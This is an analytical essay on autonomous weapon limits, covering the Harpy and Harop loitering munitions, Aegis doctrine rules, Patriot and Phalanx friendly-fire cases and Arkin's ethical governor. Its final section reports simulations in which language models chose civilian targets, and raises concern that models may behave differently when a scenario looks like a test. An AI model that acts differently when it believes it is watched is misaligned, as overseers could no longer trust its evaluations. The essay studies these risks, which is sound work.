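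Restricting targets to objects that are military by nature is a greater military disadvantage, because it would rule out autonomous attacks on supply lorries and pickups with mounted guns. An enemy could respond by relying on these vehicles more. Operators could still attack them by selecting each one. The base-rate problem is also worst for armed pickups, because they are usually rare among ordinary pickups and look very similar to them.

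The ICRC argues that its limits match present practice, but there may already be exceptions to this. Just Security cites a 2021 UN report on the possible autonomous use of Turkish Kargu-2 drones in Libya, where they attacked supply convoys and retreating fighters without a data link to an operator. The manufacturer, STM, disputes that the drones were autonomous. If they were, their targets included people who were leaving the fight and vehicles that may have been military targets only because of how they were used.

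## Loitering munitions that home on radar

A working radar is one of the easier military objects for a machine to recognise, because it has to transmit to detect anything. Several countries have built loitering munitions that search an assigned area for these transmissions and dive on their source. They are the clearest example in service of weapons that choose their own targets within an area and target class set by people.

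The best-known loitering munition that homes on radar is the Israeli Harpy. SIPRI's *Mapping the development of autonomy in weapon systems* (2017) traces it to Israel's experience in Lebanon in 1982, when Israeli forces used radar-homing missiles and decoy drones to suppress enemy air defences. According to Defense Update's *IAI Introduces New Loitering Weapons for Anti-Radiation, Precision strike* (2016), Israel Aerospace Industries (IAI) developed the Harpy, which entered service in the early 1990s. IAI's current brochure, *HARPY* (2025), calls it a "fully autonomous and independent weapon system".

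### From launch to attack

The Aviationist's *Let's Talk About The Israel Air Industries Loitering Munitions* (2022), which IAI helped to prepare, is one of the fullest public accounts. A crew programs the Harpy on the ground and launches it from a canister, usually on a truck. A rocket lifts it into the air, its wings unfold, and a piston engine takes it to the loitering area stored in its memory. According to SIPRI, the munition turns on its seeker, the sensor that finds targets, only when it arrives, so it should not attack a radar along the route, even one of a listed type.

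The seeker only receives radar pulses, and the software compares them with a stored library of air-defence radars. If several listed radars are transmitting, rules that the crew set beforehand can determine which one the Harpy attacks first. The Harpy then dives almost vertically, because most air-defence radars cannot detect objects directly above them. The current version, the Harpy NG, carries about 15 kg of explosive.

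If the radar stops transmitting before impact, the Harpy breaks off its dive and resumes circling, according to IAI publicity cited in Watts and Bode's *Automation and Autonomy in Loitering Munitions Catalogue* (2023). Ynetnews' *The missile that looks like a UAV* reports that if the main target never appears, the Harpy NG attacks a secondary target or crashes in an area the operator chose in advance. It cannot land, because landing gear would have added weight and cost. A Harpy crew therefore has to pick a crash site before launch and judge that it will still be empty hours later, whereas the drone in the sample order could fly to a recovery point.

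Public sources disagree about how long the Harpy NG can stay in the air. Ynetnews reports about nine hours at an average of 120 kilometres an hour, while Defense Update reports about six hours of loitering. The second figure may exclude the flight to the loitering area, which would take an hour and 40 minutes at that speed if the area were 200 kilometres away.

The area limit is less certain than the target list. Defense Update describes the Harpy NG as engaging emitters in an assigned area of responsibility, but a passive seeker measures the direction of a signal, not the distance to its source. A munition can estimate that distance by comparing directions measured from two places. If a radar is 20 kilometres off to one side, its direction changes by about 11 degrees as the munition flies 4 kilometres straight ahead. A one-degree error in measuring that change would give a distance of about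 18 or 22 kilometres, which could place the radar on the wrong side of the area's boundary. Public descriptions do not specify whether the Harpy checks the radar's position in this way or only its own position.

Palladyne AI's US marketing page, *HARPY Anti-Radiation Loitering Munition*, also advertises the weapon for places without satellite navigation. Keeping the weapon within its area limit there would depend on another way of finding its position.

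### How it differs from an anti-radiation missile

Aircrews have attacked radars with homing missiles since the Vietnam War. With an anti-radiation missile such as the American HARM, the crew normally detects a particular radar and fires at it. Britain's ALARM, which the Royal Air Force retired in 2013, could cover its full range of 93 kilometres in little more than two minutes at top speed, while the Harpy would need about three quarters of an hour to fly that far.

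Anti-radiation missiles such as the HARM cannot wait long for a radar to transmit. Radar crews can transmit for a few seconds and switch off before an aircraft carrying a HARM gets a fix on them. StrategyPage's *Air Weapons* (2016) calls this one of the oldest tricks and says it is still useful. A HARM that loses the signal can continue towards the place where it last detected the radar, but it may miss. The ALARM missile could wait a little longer by climbing and hanging from a parachute until the radar came back on. A loitering munition such as the Harpy can wait for hours. It can suppress a radar without hitting anything, because the crew must either stay off the air, which leaves the sky open to enemy aircraft, or transmit and risk an attack.

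This ability to wait also makes the Harpy an autonomous weapon under the US directive, because its crew, like that of the weapon in the sample order, specifies only an area and some types of radar. A HARM fired at a radar that the crew has detected is semi-autonomous, because the crew selected the target. Just Security says only that the Harpy was "arguably" autonomous under the Pentagon's definition, and some caution is reasonable because the classification depends on how a weapon is used as well as how it is designed. If a crew had located one radar and drew the area so tightly that no other emitter could be inside it, the crew would have selected the target itself.

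### Putting an operator in control

IAI developed the Harop from the Harpy. The two share a launcher and an airframe, but the Harop has a daylight and infrared camera instead of the radar seeker, and a two-way data link with a range of about 200 kilometres. An operator watches the video, chooses a target and starts the attack. The operator can call off the attack before impact and send the munition back on patrol. IAI's *HAROP* (2025) lists command posts, supply depots and tanks as targets, along with air defences. Because an operator chooses the target, the Harop can attack a much wider class of targets than a radar library would allow.

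The names Harpy and Harop do not reliably indicate whether a person or the weapon decides to attack. SIPRI counted the Harop among four systems that could find and attack targets by themselves, and thought that crews reserved this mode for air defences. It also reported that the Harpy NG has a mode in which a person stays in control. In its brochures, IAI describes the Harpy as autonomous and the Harop as operator-controlled. The brochures are the better guide to what the company sells now, but customers may have other versions, and Watts and Bode record that IAI also developed a data link for the Harpy.

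The smaller Mini Harpy has both a radar seeker and a camera. The seeker can point the camera towards a signal so that an operator can look at the source before approving an attack. An IAI executive said the company designed it for targets that "blink" for a few seconds at a time, and Janes' *IAI announces new Mini Harpy loitering munition* describes it as a combination of the two larger weapons. IAI's *Mini HARPY* (2025) advertises the "man in the loop" as a way to avoid collateral damage, which makes sense only if relying on a radar signal alone carries that risk. However, according to The Aviationist, the Mini Harpy can also attack transmitting targets without approval.

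### American, Chinese and Taiwanese systems

The United States worked on a similar weapon, the AGM-136 Tacit Rainbow, from 1982 to 1991. Bombers, fighters or ground launchers would have released these 195 kg missiles in large numbers ahead of crewed aircraft. Each would have flown up to 450 kilometres to a programmed zone and patrolled there until it detected a radar. Tacit Rainbow never entered service. Work on a West German equivalent ended in 1994 after its developers failed to produce a working seeker.

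SIPRI also lists several later American, British and German munitions with autonomous attack modes, mostly for targets other than radars. None got beyond development, which SIPRI attributes to cost, technical problems and controversy over letting machines choose targets. The US Air Force was reportedly reluctant to own a weapon it could not control at all times. If so, at least one major air force considered bounded autonomy in this period and found the limits insufficient.

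China bought Harpys in the mid-1990s. DIMSE, a database of Israeli arms exports, reports that observers spotted them in a Chinese exercise in 2002. In 2004, when China sent them to Israel for an upgrade, the United States demanded that Israel keep them. Israel returned them without the upgrade. China has since marketed the ASN-301, which looks almost identical to the Harpy. Its exporter says it can detect radars 25 kilometres away and store up to eight preset targets. Taiwan's Chien Hsiang also closely resembles the Harpy, though officials at its state-owned developer call the similarity coincidental. Taiwan planned to have 104 of them by 2025.

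| Weapon | Range | Endurance | What selects the target |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Harpy NG | 200 km | About 9 hours | Software |
| Harop | 200 km | 9 hours | An operator, according to IAI |
| Mini Harpy | 100 km | 1 hour | Software or an operator |
| ASN-301 | About 290 km, reportedly | About 4 hours, reportedly | Software |
| Chien Hsiang | 1,000 km | 5 hours | Software, possibly without supervision |

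The ranges in the table are not really comparable. A Harpy NG could fly 1,080 kilometres in nine hours at 120 kilometres an hour, so its listed range of 200 kilometres is probably the distance at which it can patrol. The Chien Hsiang could fly 925 kilometres in five hours at its reported top speed of 185 kilometres an hour, so its listed range of 1,000 kilometres looks like a rounded figure for the whole flight, with no time left for patrolling. If it loses a radar's signal, it can reportedly circle for another 500 kilometres, or nearly three hours even at top speed, in case the radar comes back on.

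### Why radars make a good target class

An area may contain thousands of vehicles but only a handful of powerful radars, so software that looks for radars has far fewer chances to make a mistake. Suppose a district has two type K radars and eight other transmitters strong enough for the seeker to examine. If the seeker recognises 90% of type K radars and mistakes 1% of the other transmitters for type K, it will make on average 1.8 correct matches and 0.08 wrong ones, so about 96% of its matches will be correct. With the same error rates, the hypothetical classifier that searched for 10 rocket launchers among 1,000 vehicles was right only 48% of the time.

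Radar signals are also distinctive. Engineers choose the frequency, length and spacing of the pulses to suit the radar's purpose, so a tracking radar that guides missiles emits different pulses from a weather radar. Modern radars can vary these features, which makes matching harder, but civilian equipment rarely produces a signal like an air-defence radar's by accident. Most of the radars in an air-defence library are also military by nature, so their legal status does not depend on who is using them at the time.

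A further advantage is that a signal shows the radar is working at that moment. A heat template could match a tank that its crew abandoned yesterday, but a radar that is transmitting is very probably still in use. The operators can also end an attack by switching the radar off. Soldiers in a tank have no comparable way to stop a missile that recognises the tank's shape.

### What the signal leaves out

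A radio signal carries no information about people near the antenna. An anti-radiation seeker would receive the same pulses from a radar in an empty field as from one with a family sheltering against its trailer. The Harpy's steep dive and small warhead limit the damage, but its abort rule responds only to the radar. That leaves the limits on area and time as the only way to protect bystanders.

The ASN-301's seeker reportedly covers 2 to 16 gigahertz, a range that includes many civilian radars. Ships navigate with radars at around 3 and 9.4 gigahertz, and many airport surveillance radars work just below 3 gigahertz. The weapon therefore cannot distinguish military radars from civilian ones by frequency alone, and depends on the finer details in its library. Navies and coastguards also buy commercial marine radars, and a state may use one long-range radar both to warn of attack and to direct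 airliners. Even a perfect match would identify only the radar's model, not whether the radar is a lawful target or how much civilian harm its loss would cause.

A radar's model is not enough to identify whose radar it is. Russia and Ukraine have both used the Soviet-designed S-300 air-defence system, and NATO member Greece owns it too. A force can safely leave its own radars out of a munition's target library only if the enemy has none of the same type. Otherwise, planners need another limit, such as an area that excludes friendly batteries, and must update it as those batteries move.

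### Mistakes by anti-radiation missiles

No comparable public list of Harpy errors exists, so the best evidence about homing on radar comes from missiles that aircrews launched. None of the cases below is an error by an autonomous loitering munition.

On 28 April 1999, during NATO's air campaign against Yugoslavia, an aircraft fired a HARM at a Yugoslav air-defence radar. The missile missed, flew into Bulgaria and hit a house in a suburb of Sofia, roughly 50 kilometres from the border, injuring nobody. The crew had picked a proper target, but the missile flew far outside the area where anyone had intended to use force. A signature limit offers no protection once a weapon has lost the signature. The later American AARGM missile combines radar homing with satellite navigation, and planners can mark zones where it may or may not strike. A munition with a working area limit should handle this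 kind of failure better than the HARM did in 1999.

On 24 March 2003, the pilot of a US F-16 over Iraq received a warning that a radar had locked on to the aircraft, and fired a HARM at it. The radar belonged to a US Patriot battery. The missile damaged the radar but hurt no one. Shortly before, another Patriot battery had shot down a British Tornado and killed both of its crew, so a pilot had good reason to fear even a friendly lock-on. The missile homed correctly on an air-defence radar that was tracking an aircraft, and the only error was about which side the radar belonged to.

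In April 1972, US aircraft off North Vietnam mistakenly hit the cruiser USS *Worden* with two radar-homing missiles and killed a sailor. In 1991, the crew of an F-4G escorting a B-52 mistook the bomber's tail-gun radar for an Iraqi gun site and fired a HARM radar-homing missile, which damaged the bomber's tail.

Defenders of autonomy can fairly point out that a person authorised each of these shots and that approval under pressure did not prevent the mistakes. A Harpy with no Patriot or B-52 radar in its library should not have made the last three kinds of error. But a human crew also had sources such as a radio, a map of friendly units and a view out of the cockpit, while an unsupervised munition has only the information planners loaded before launch. If both sides use the same type of radar, or a friendly battery has moved into the area, it would make the same mistake as the F-16 pilot,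 with no way to check first.

### Combat use up to 2026

Nobody has publicly documented a combat attack in which a Harpy clearly selected a radar and struck it without human approval. *Loitering Munitions and Unpredictability* (Bode and Watts, 2023) cites the ICRC as saying it remains unclear whether forces have ever fielded such systems in an autonomous mode. IAI claims "remarkable and unmatched mission success in combat" for the Harpy but gives no dates, places or numbers.

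The Harop's record is much better known. In April 2016 Azerbaijan used it against Armenian forces in Nagorno-Karabakh and hit six targets, including artillery, air defences and a bus carrying volunteers. Armenia's defence ministry said the attack on the bus killed seven people. According to SIPRI, Azerbaijan reportedly kept an operator in control. Azerbaijan used Harops again in the 2020 war to destroy air-defence systems, and an adviser to its president called them very effective. That war shows that loitering munitions can defeat air defences, but it is poor evidence about autonomy because an operator normally chooses the Harop's target on a screen.

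The same uncertainty applies to the fighting between India and Pakistan in May 2025. India said it had attacked Pakistani air-defence radars, and Pakistan said it had shot down at least 25 Harops. Some Indian news reports also mentioned Harpys. Neither government published an account of how the munitions selected their targets.

A weapon can destroy a radar without homing on its signal. *Houthi rebels flying Iranian-made 'Kamikaze drones' into surveillance radars* (Diamond, 2017) covered a report by Conflict Armament Research that Houthi forces in Yemen were ramming drones into Patriot radars. The investigators thought that the Houthis had programmed the drones with the radars' coordinates. If so, the drones were in effect cheap cruise missiles, and people chose every target.

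An Iranian drone destroyed a US Patriot radar in Bahrain on 21 November 2026, according to two US officials quoted by The New York Times and cited in Militarnyi's *Iran Destroys Patriot Radar in Bahrain, U.S. Officials Acknowledge Loss* (2026). This newest case is harder to classify because how the drone found the radar is not public. Stored coordinates would have been enough, since Iran had claimed attacks on radars at two named bases. Camera-guided drones in Ukraine fall outside this category because they do not match radar signals.

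### How much the service record proves

There is a reasonable case that the Harpy is a success for bounded autonomy. Israel, India, South Korea, Turkey and China have all acquired it, and no one has publicly shown that it attacked a civilian or friendly radar. SIPRI expected most governments and campaigners to consider the current uses of existing autonomous systems largely unproblematic. If machines that select their own targets were bound to escape human control, one might expect some sign of it after more than three decades.

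How long a military has owned these munitions does not show how reliably they select targets, because keeping a munition in a sealed canister does not test its target library. No public source gives the number of autonomous attacks or the number of errors. There could have been zero, a dozen or several hundred attacks. Even 100 such attacks without one wrong target would show, with 95% confidence, only that the error rate was below about 3%.

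Marketing figures do not show how well the Harpy performs without an operator. Naval News' *Loitering Munitions*, which is sponsored content, reports that IAI has delivered thousands of loitering munitions and that "hundreds" of Harops achieved 98% mission success in combat. It does not define "success," so a strike on the wrong vehicle might count if the munition flew and exploded as planned. More importantly, the Harop has an operator watching the screen, so its results cannot show that a weapon would do as well without one. IAI's brochure also credits the Harpy with over 40 years of field experience in 2025, but the weapon was first tested in 1989, so the company is presumably counting years of development.

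The absence of reported errors is also weak evidence that none occurred. The attacker may never see a site it strikes behind enemy lines, and a munition that destroys itself leaves little evidence of why it chose its target. The defender has reasons to hide losses. In the Bahrain case, a US official first told CBS News that the attack had damaged no US military facilities. The report that it had destroyed a radar came 11 days after the strike, and the Pentagon's spokesperson dismissed most of the article without addressing the radar. If the loss of a major US radar is this hard to confirm, a mistaken attack on a coastal radar in a smaller war could easily go unrecorded.

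Bode and Watts draw nearly the opposite lesson from the same history. They argue that decades of sensor-based targeting have quietly lowered the standard of human control that governments accept, and they want people to assess each attack in real time. Their study of 24 loitering munitions shows convincingly that makers have built more autonomy into these weapons. It is less convincing on how soldiers use them, and the lack of data on use weakens the manufacturer's case as well. Bode and Watts acknowledge that they relied on brochures and news reports and could not tell which functions armies had fielded.

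The record shows that engineers can build a weapon with a stored area, a list of target signatures and a rule for breaking off an attack, and that cautious governments will buy it. Air-defence radars are also a sensible model for the class of target to allow, since few other military objects are as sparse and distinctive. But this evidence gives almost no support for extending the same authority to weapons that target lorries or people, even if the Harpy's unpublished record turns out to be faultless.

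More evidence may come from the United States. In June 2026 the American company Palladyne AI agreed with IAI to manufacture the Harpy, Harop and Mini Harpy and market them to the US military (Singsit, 2026, *Palladyne AI gains US rights to IAI's HARPY, HAROP, Mini HARPY systems*). If the Pentagon wanted to field the Harpy in its autonomous mode, it would have to put the weapon through the tests that the 2023 directive requires. Those tests could measure how often the Harpy confuses one radar with another and how well it stays within its area, though the results would probably be classified.

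## Rules of engagement written as machine conditions

The sample order forbids any attack that breaks the rules of engagement loaded for the mission. Military authorities write those rules for people, so someone has to turn each one into a test that software can run on sensor data. Navies have long done this because a ship under missile attack may have only seconds to respond.

### How an Aegis crew writes its orders

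Aegis is the combat system on US Navy destroyers and cruisers. It links radar, computers and missiles, and can run an engagement from detection to launch without human input. The crew types in "doctrine statements" that control what it does automatically. In the Naval War College paper *Trust in the Machine*, Montgomery (2019) describes these as if-then rules about a radar track, the record the system keeps of one moving contact. A statement can test the track's category (air, surface or underwater), position, motion and identity, and the contact's reply to an "identification friend or foe" (IFF) signal, a coded radio challenge that friendly aircraft answer automatically.

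Other rules help identify a detected object. Johns Hopkins APL, a US research laboratory, describes identification doctrine for networked forces as logic based on the object's speed, its IFF (identification friend or foe) replies, and its position relative to borders and airways. One unit enters the doctrine and all the others apply it, so a mistake in it would affect the whole network.

Before a deployment, the crew collects data on the threats it may meet and writes doctrine statements to match. It should revise them when the ship moves to another region. According to Paul Scharre's 2018 book *Army of None*, the ship runs for some time on arrival with the doctrine switched on and the weapons off, so that sailors can see how the rules respond to local traffic. This check is sensible for any envelope and takes little effort, but peacetime traffic cannot show how the rules will behave in a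 battle.

Aegis has four modes. In Manual, the crew works through each step of an engagement. In Semi-Auto, the computer prepares part of the firing solution, and in Auto SM it prepares more, but a person still has to fire. In Auto-Special, the computer fires at any track that matches the active doctrine. Scharre watched a crew demonstrate all four in a simulator. The manual shot took well under a minute, Semi-Auto took less than half as long, and Auto-Special took only a few seconds.

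Only the captain may activate doctrine for the weapons. The captain can pre-delegate that power to the tactical action officer on watch, but only in writing. While a physical key, the Fire Inhibit Switch, is at red, no voltage reaches the weapons, regardless of the software's output. In Scharre's demonstration, the officer turned the key to green for each shot and straight back to red afterwards, even in Auto-Special. The crew also destroyed one simulated missile in flight after the computer had launched it.

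The Navy normally has a person decide whether to fire. Montgomery's interviews with operators suggest that this is partly due to distrust. Crews do not fully understand how doctrine statements interact, and they know that weather and coastlines can make radar show contacts that do not exist. A Navy specification for ships' manuals, *MIL-DTL-24784/3B (SH)*, requires the manuals to describe the effects of doctrine that crews insert by hand, but these descriptions evidently do not make the combined effect easy to predict.

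### One statement, line by line

Real doctrine statements are secret, so the following example is invented. It is for a destroyer that expects low-flying missiles from a coast to its north-west.

| Line | Purpose |
| --- | --- |
| IF category is air | Excludes boats and submarines |
| AND range is under 25 km | Covers roughly the distance at which a ship's radar can first see something just above the waves |
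| AND bearing is between 270 and 360 degrees | Covers only the side facing the hostile coast |
| AND height is under 50 m | Excludes aircraft at normal flying heights |
| AND speed is over 250 metres per second | Excludes helicopters and light aircraft |
| AND the track will pass within 1 km of the ship | Excludes traffic that is only crossing the area |
| AND there is no valid friendly IFF reply | Excludes friendly aircraft with working equipment |
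| THEN respond in Auto-Special | Fires without asking, if the key is at green |

A missile flying at 300 metres per second covers 25 kilometres in 83 seconds, which is long enough for a practised crew to fire manually. One flying at 1,000 metres per second, about three times the speed of sound, covers the same distance in 25 seconds. The captain might therefore write two statements, one that assigns Semi-Auto to slower tracks and another that assigns Auto-Special to the fastest.

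Under this statement, the system would not have fired on Iran Air Flight 655. In July 1988, during a gun battle with Iranian boats, the crew of the Aegis cruiser USS *Vincennes* mistook the airliner for an F-14 fighter and shot it down, killing all 290 people on board. The airliner was climbing through about four kilometres, so it would have failed the height test. Scharre argues that a system following well-crafted doctrine should not have fired, since the aircraft was on a commercial route and sending a civilian IFF code.

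The argument is sound only for some of the statements the captain could have activated. A captain who feared an attack by fighters might have written a rule for aircraft that approach from Iran and ignore warnings, and Flight 655 did both. The invented statement can fail too, because a damaged friendly jet returning low and fast with a broken transponder would meet all its conditions, and the ship would fire on it.

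Each condition added to a statement narrows it. But if matching any one statement is enough to trigger a response, each new statement increases the number of things the ship may shoot at, however carefully the crew writes it.

### Patriot, Phalanx and Iron Dome

Other defences use fewer or different tests. ARI's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026) lists Aegis, the Army's Patriot missile batteries and the Navy's Phalanx gun among the systems that can select and engage targets themselves under defined conditions. US policy exempts supervised defences of this kind from senior review.

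| System | Main tests | People's role in the most automatic mode |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Aegis | Category, position, motion, identity, IFF reply | Captain activates it; an officer holds the key |
| Patriot | Speed, height, IFF reply | Crew watches and can stop it |
| Phalanx | Speed and course towards the ship | Crew switches it on and can hold fire |
| Iron Dome | Predicted point of impact | Soldiers supervise; public accounts differ on whether they approve each launch |

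Patriot shows what can go wrong when the crew misunderstands the mode. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, two of the Patriot batteries' 11 engagements destroyed friendly aircraft. Scharre reconstructs both incidents in *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk*, written for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS) in 2016. In one, the computer classified a British Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, the IFF system failed, and an operator accepted the classification and approved the shot. According to Montgomery, the batteries were in a supervised automatic mode at the time. The version with an approval is more convincing because it is more specific, and *Army of None* identifies the person who approved the shot as a 22-year-old second lieutenant fresh out of training. In both versions, the crew was present but did not correct the machine's error.

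Nine days later a battery picked up a false missile track, probably because of electromagnetic interference. Commanders had been keeping the launchers on standby to prevent automatic firing. The operator switched the battery to "ready" to prepare, but either did not know or had forgotten that it was in auto-fire mode. In that mode, switching to "ready" caused the battery to fire, and its missile killed the pilot of a US Navy F/A-18. Each setting was reasonable by itself, and nobody consciously decided to fire. A crew needs to see on one display what the current combination of settings permits, and a physical key like the one on Aegis ships gives the crew another chance to prevent a launch.

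Phalanx is a radar-guided gun that shoots down missiles that have got past a ship's other defences. It does not check IFF, and its firing conditions require little more than a fast object heading towards the ship. In the 1991 Gulf War, a Phalanx on the USS *Jarrett*, in an automatic mode, fired at chaff, the metal strips that ships release to confuse missiles. The battleship USS *Missouri* had released the chaff, and four rounds hit the battleship.

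Israel's Iron Dome, which intercepts rockets and shells, calculates where each one will land and ignores those heading for open ground. Its main condition for firing is therefore the harm an attack would do. Sensor data can still trigger it wrongly. In March 2018 it launched about 20 interceptors at machine-gun fire from Gaza, and the Israeli army blamed an over-sensitive setting.

By contrast, the US C-RAM system, which protects bases from rockets and mortars, lets software forbid an attack but not authorise one. According to CNAS, the software draws a "Do Not Engage Sector" around each friendly aircraft, and a person must approve every shot. This is a good division when there is time for a person to decide, because software tracks aircraft more reliably than people do, while a person may notice something that no rule covers.

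### Orders that already resemble an envelope

Armed forces also limit human crews with standard orders that are easy to write as machine conditions. Air defence units, for example, work under one of three weapons control states.

| State | What a crew may fire at | Treatment of an unidentified aircraft |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Weapons free | Anything it has not positively identified as friendly | May fire |
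| Weapons tight | Only what it has positively identified as hostile | May not fire |
| Weapons hold | Only in self-defence or on a formal order | May not fire, unless it is attacking |

The sample order counts "unknown" as "false", so it corresponds to weapons tight. How an order treats "unknown" matters most where there are many friendly aircraft. Coalition aircraft flew 41,000 sorties early in the 2003 invasion. If transponders had failed on 1% of them, an area-wide weapons-free rule would have exposed 410 friendly flights to attack by their own side.

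The self-defence exception makes weapons hold hard to program. U.S. Air Force doctrine treats self-defence as inherent in all rules of engagement and weapon control procedures, and separate instructions determine whether this extends to defending others. A crew under weapons hold may therefore fire if it judges that an attack is coming. To give an uncrewed weapon the same exception, programmers must define an imminent attack and decide whether a replaceable machine should kill people to save itself.

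Engagement zones and kill boxes are limits on area. An engagement zone is a block of airspace in which one type of defence, such as fighters or missiles, is normally responsible for shooting. A kill box is a block of ground and airspace where aircraft may attack surface targets without further coordination with the commander who set it up. Planners often draw kill boxes on a standard grid whose cells measure half a degree of latitude by half a degree of longitude. At 35 degrees north, a cell covers about 2,500 square kilometres, 25 times the area of the square in the sample order.

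A kill box mainly prevents friendly forces from hitting one another. Despite its name, it does not make everything inside a target, and aircrews must still identify each target and follow the rules of engagement. A weapon programmed to "attack anything in the box" would stay within the same area but lack the restraint that pilots exercise.

### Which rules a machine can test

| Rule for a person | Possible machine test | What the test can miss |
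| --- | --- | --- |
| Do not attack outside the zone | Estimated position is inside a stored boundary | Navigation errors |
| Do not fire on friendly aircraft | No valid IFF reply | Broken or imitated transponders |
| Fire only at contacts moving like missiles | Speed and height are within set ranges | Friendly jets flying low and fast |
| Respond to hostile intent | Approaching, ignoring warnings, radar locked on | Why the other side is doing so |
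| Do not cause excessive civilian harm | Estimated deaths are below a fixed number | Whether the number still suits the situation |
| Spare those who surrender | Raised hands, white flag, weapon on the ground | Any signal that is not on the list |

Rules about location, speed and IFF replies translate well into machine conditions because they already refer to things sensors measure. Tests of these conditions can fail, but engineers can estimate how often and add margins for error.

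Hostile intent is hard to express as a machine condition. US rules define it as the threat of imminent use of force, but a machine can observe only behaviour that often accompanies such a threat. Iran Air Flight 655, which a US warship shot down in 1988, had flown towards the ship and not answered its warnings, but it had no hostile intent. In 2003 an F-16 pilot fired at a friendly Patriot radar because it had locked on to the aircraft. Both cases show that people misjudge intent too. But a person can consider whether an airliner would show the same signs, while a fixed list gives the same result whenever those signs appear.

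Proportionality is hard to write as a machine condition because it compares civilian harm with military advantage, which no sensor measures. Staff can set a ceiling, such as no attack with more than five expected civilian deaths. The software then applies the commander's earlier judgement, and the ceiling stays at five even if headquarters has since cancelled the raid that justified it.

Surrender is difficult to write as a machine condition because people improvise the signal with whatever they have. Someone who wants to surrender to a machine has to guess which signals it was programmed to recognize.

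Planners can reduce these problems by choosing situations where the difficult rules hardly matter. Aegis doctrine works against missiles at sea partly because a missile cannot surrender and has no civilians on board. A force that applies the same kind of rule on a road in a town has to address every row of the table.

### Arkin's ethical governor

Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, wanted to encode the difficult rules too. In 2008 and 2009 he and his colleagues proposed an "ethical governor" for armed robots. *Practical Challenges in Explicit Ethical Machine Reasoning* (2018) says the governor is generally considered the first working example of explicit ethical reasoning by a machine. It is a separate module between the weapon and the software that proposes an attack, and it works in four steps.

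1. The targeting software proposes an attack and passes on what it has concluded about the target and its surroundings.
2. The governor checks the proposal against prohibitions from the law of war and the rules of engagement. A single violation blocks the attack.
3. It checks whether at least one rule for the mission positively requires an attack on this target. Without such a rule it also blocks the attack.
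4. It estimates civilian harm for the available weapons and aiming points, compares this with the importance that people have assigned to the target, and either picks an acceptable option or refuses.

The third step is stricter than the sample order, which permits any attack that passes its tests. In one simulation, Arkin's team recreated a 2006 incident in which US forces found a large gathering of suspected Taliban fighters in Afghanistan but held fire because the group was in a cemetery. The governor also blocked the attack.

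That success shows the design's main weakness. A cemetery is a shape on a map, so the rule that decided the case was easy to apply. The programmers had supplied the difficult fact, that the people were fighters and not mourners. *Criticizing Ethics According to Artificial Intelligence* (2024) makes the general point that someone or something must classify the situation before coded rules can apply. If a governor receives "combatant, armed" as the description of a shepherd with a stick, it will apply the law of war correctly to that input and permit the attack. *Mechanical Conscience* (2026) notes that researchers have developed ways to prove properties of such governors' decisions. However, a proof that a decision follows from the rules and inputs does not show that the inputs are correct.

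*Humanitarian Algorithms* (2014) objects that the governor only restrains attacks that other software generates, and that it cannot learn. For pre-delegated force these look more like advantages, because a module that can only block attacks cannot start one, and a module that does not learn cannot drift from the limits people approved. *Mechanical Conscience* makes the more serious criticism that governors judge single actions or short plans. Ten attacks might each pass but together destroy a village's water supply. Limiting the number of attacks would help, but only crudely.

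Arkin's main reply to critics, in a 2010 article in the *Journal of Military Ethics*, was that robots need only behave better than soldiers, not perfectly, because soldiers sometimes commit crimes out of fear, anger and revenge. A robot does not need to protect itself, so it can hold fire in uncertain cases, even if that leads to its destruction. Arkin limited the claim to narrow missions alongside soldiers and later supported a moratorium until robots could meet that standard.

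The reply works against anyone who demands perfection, and the point about self-protection identifies a real advantage. But it doesn't solve the problem of inputs. A robot that feels no fear but misidentifies shepherds as fighters could still kill more civilians than frightened soldiers do, and nobody has published a comparison from realistic combat. Holding fire when unsure also requires software that can detect when its classifications are uncertain, and classifiers often assign high confidence to objects unlike any in their training data.

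### New ways to encode the rules

Recent work has made rules easier to write and check. *Runtime Enforcement for Operationalizing Ethics in Autonomous Systems* (2026) uses rules with a trigger, a response and a series of exceptions, and the last exception that applies takes priority. For example, a naval rule might have a ship engage any fast contact that approaches it. The first exception would make the ship hold fire if the contact sends a friendly reply, and the second would make it engage if the contact has fired on it. If a programmer swaps the two exceptions, the ship holds fire on an attacker that sends a friendly reply. An officer might not notice the difference in a written order, but software can search for such conflicts before a mission.

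In *Dimensions of Autonomous Decision-making*, Stumborg, Roh and Rosen (2021) began with the policies themselves. They collected 565 questions about risk from hundreds of documents and worded them so that a buyer could turn each into a contractual requirement. One of their 13 categories covers whether a mission's length and area could invalidate the assessments that people made beforehand. The method is useful for exposing gaps, but how well a requirement to "identify protected persons" can be checked depends on the test that someone designs for it.

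*Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) proposes running rules of engagement and the commander's intent as executable legal clauses that a legal officer has reviewed. For chosen classes of engagement, several officers would each control a separate legal check, and force would require an "allow" from every check, so a single compromised component could not authorise an attack. The proposal leaves lethal autonomous weapons to a later paper. It also describes the commander's judgement as applying to each engagement at machine speed. That can only be a judgement the commander made earlier, so it has all the problems of outdated limits.

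### Language models and the rules of engagement

Language models can read orders in ordinary English, which may avoid the need to translate them into machine conditions. *Policy-Aware Edge LLM-RAG Framework for Internet of Battlefield Things Mission Orchestration* (2026) gives a model ten written rules for guarding a checkpoint and uses a second model to judge its decisions. One rule forbids pursuing people beyond the perimeter without authorisation, and applying it requires little more than a position and a record of permission. Others depend on whether sensor evidence confirms hostile intent or whether someone suspects that civilians are present. The rules sensibly default to defensive monitoring when intent is ambiguous, but the model must still decide when that is the case, and a second model with similar training may make the same mistakes.

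Tests so far give little reason to trust models with such decisions. Drinkall (2025), in *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War*, ran 90 simulated crises in three regions with GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 and LLaMA 3.1. All three models chose civilian objects as targets, with breach rates from 16.7% to 66.7%. Newer models have since replaced them and may do better, but *ARMOR 2025* (2026) still found systematic failures when it tested 21 models on questions drawn from the law of war, the rules of engagement and US military ethics regulations.

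A model can answer a question about distinction correctly and still target a power station in the middle of a long simulated crisis, so a good score on questions would not be enough. Good conduct in simulations might not carry over to operations either, because models may behave differently when a scenario looks like a test. The title of *Language models judge war differently when tested for alignment* (2026) raises this concern.

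Models could be more useful before launch. A model could draft conditions from a written order and look for cases where they conflict. Staff could then run the conditions against recorded traffic with the weapons off, as Aegis crews do. The model's mistakes would appear in text that an officer can read and reject.

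## Setting limits for many weapons at once

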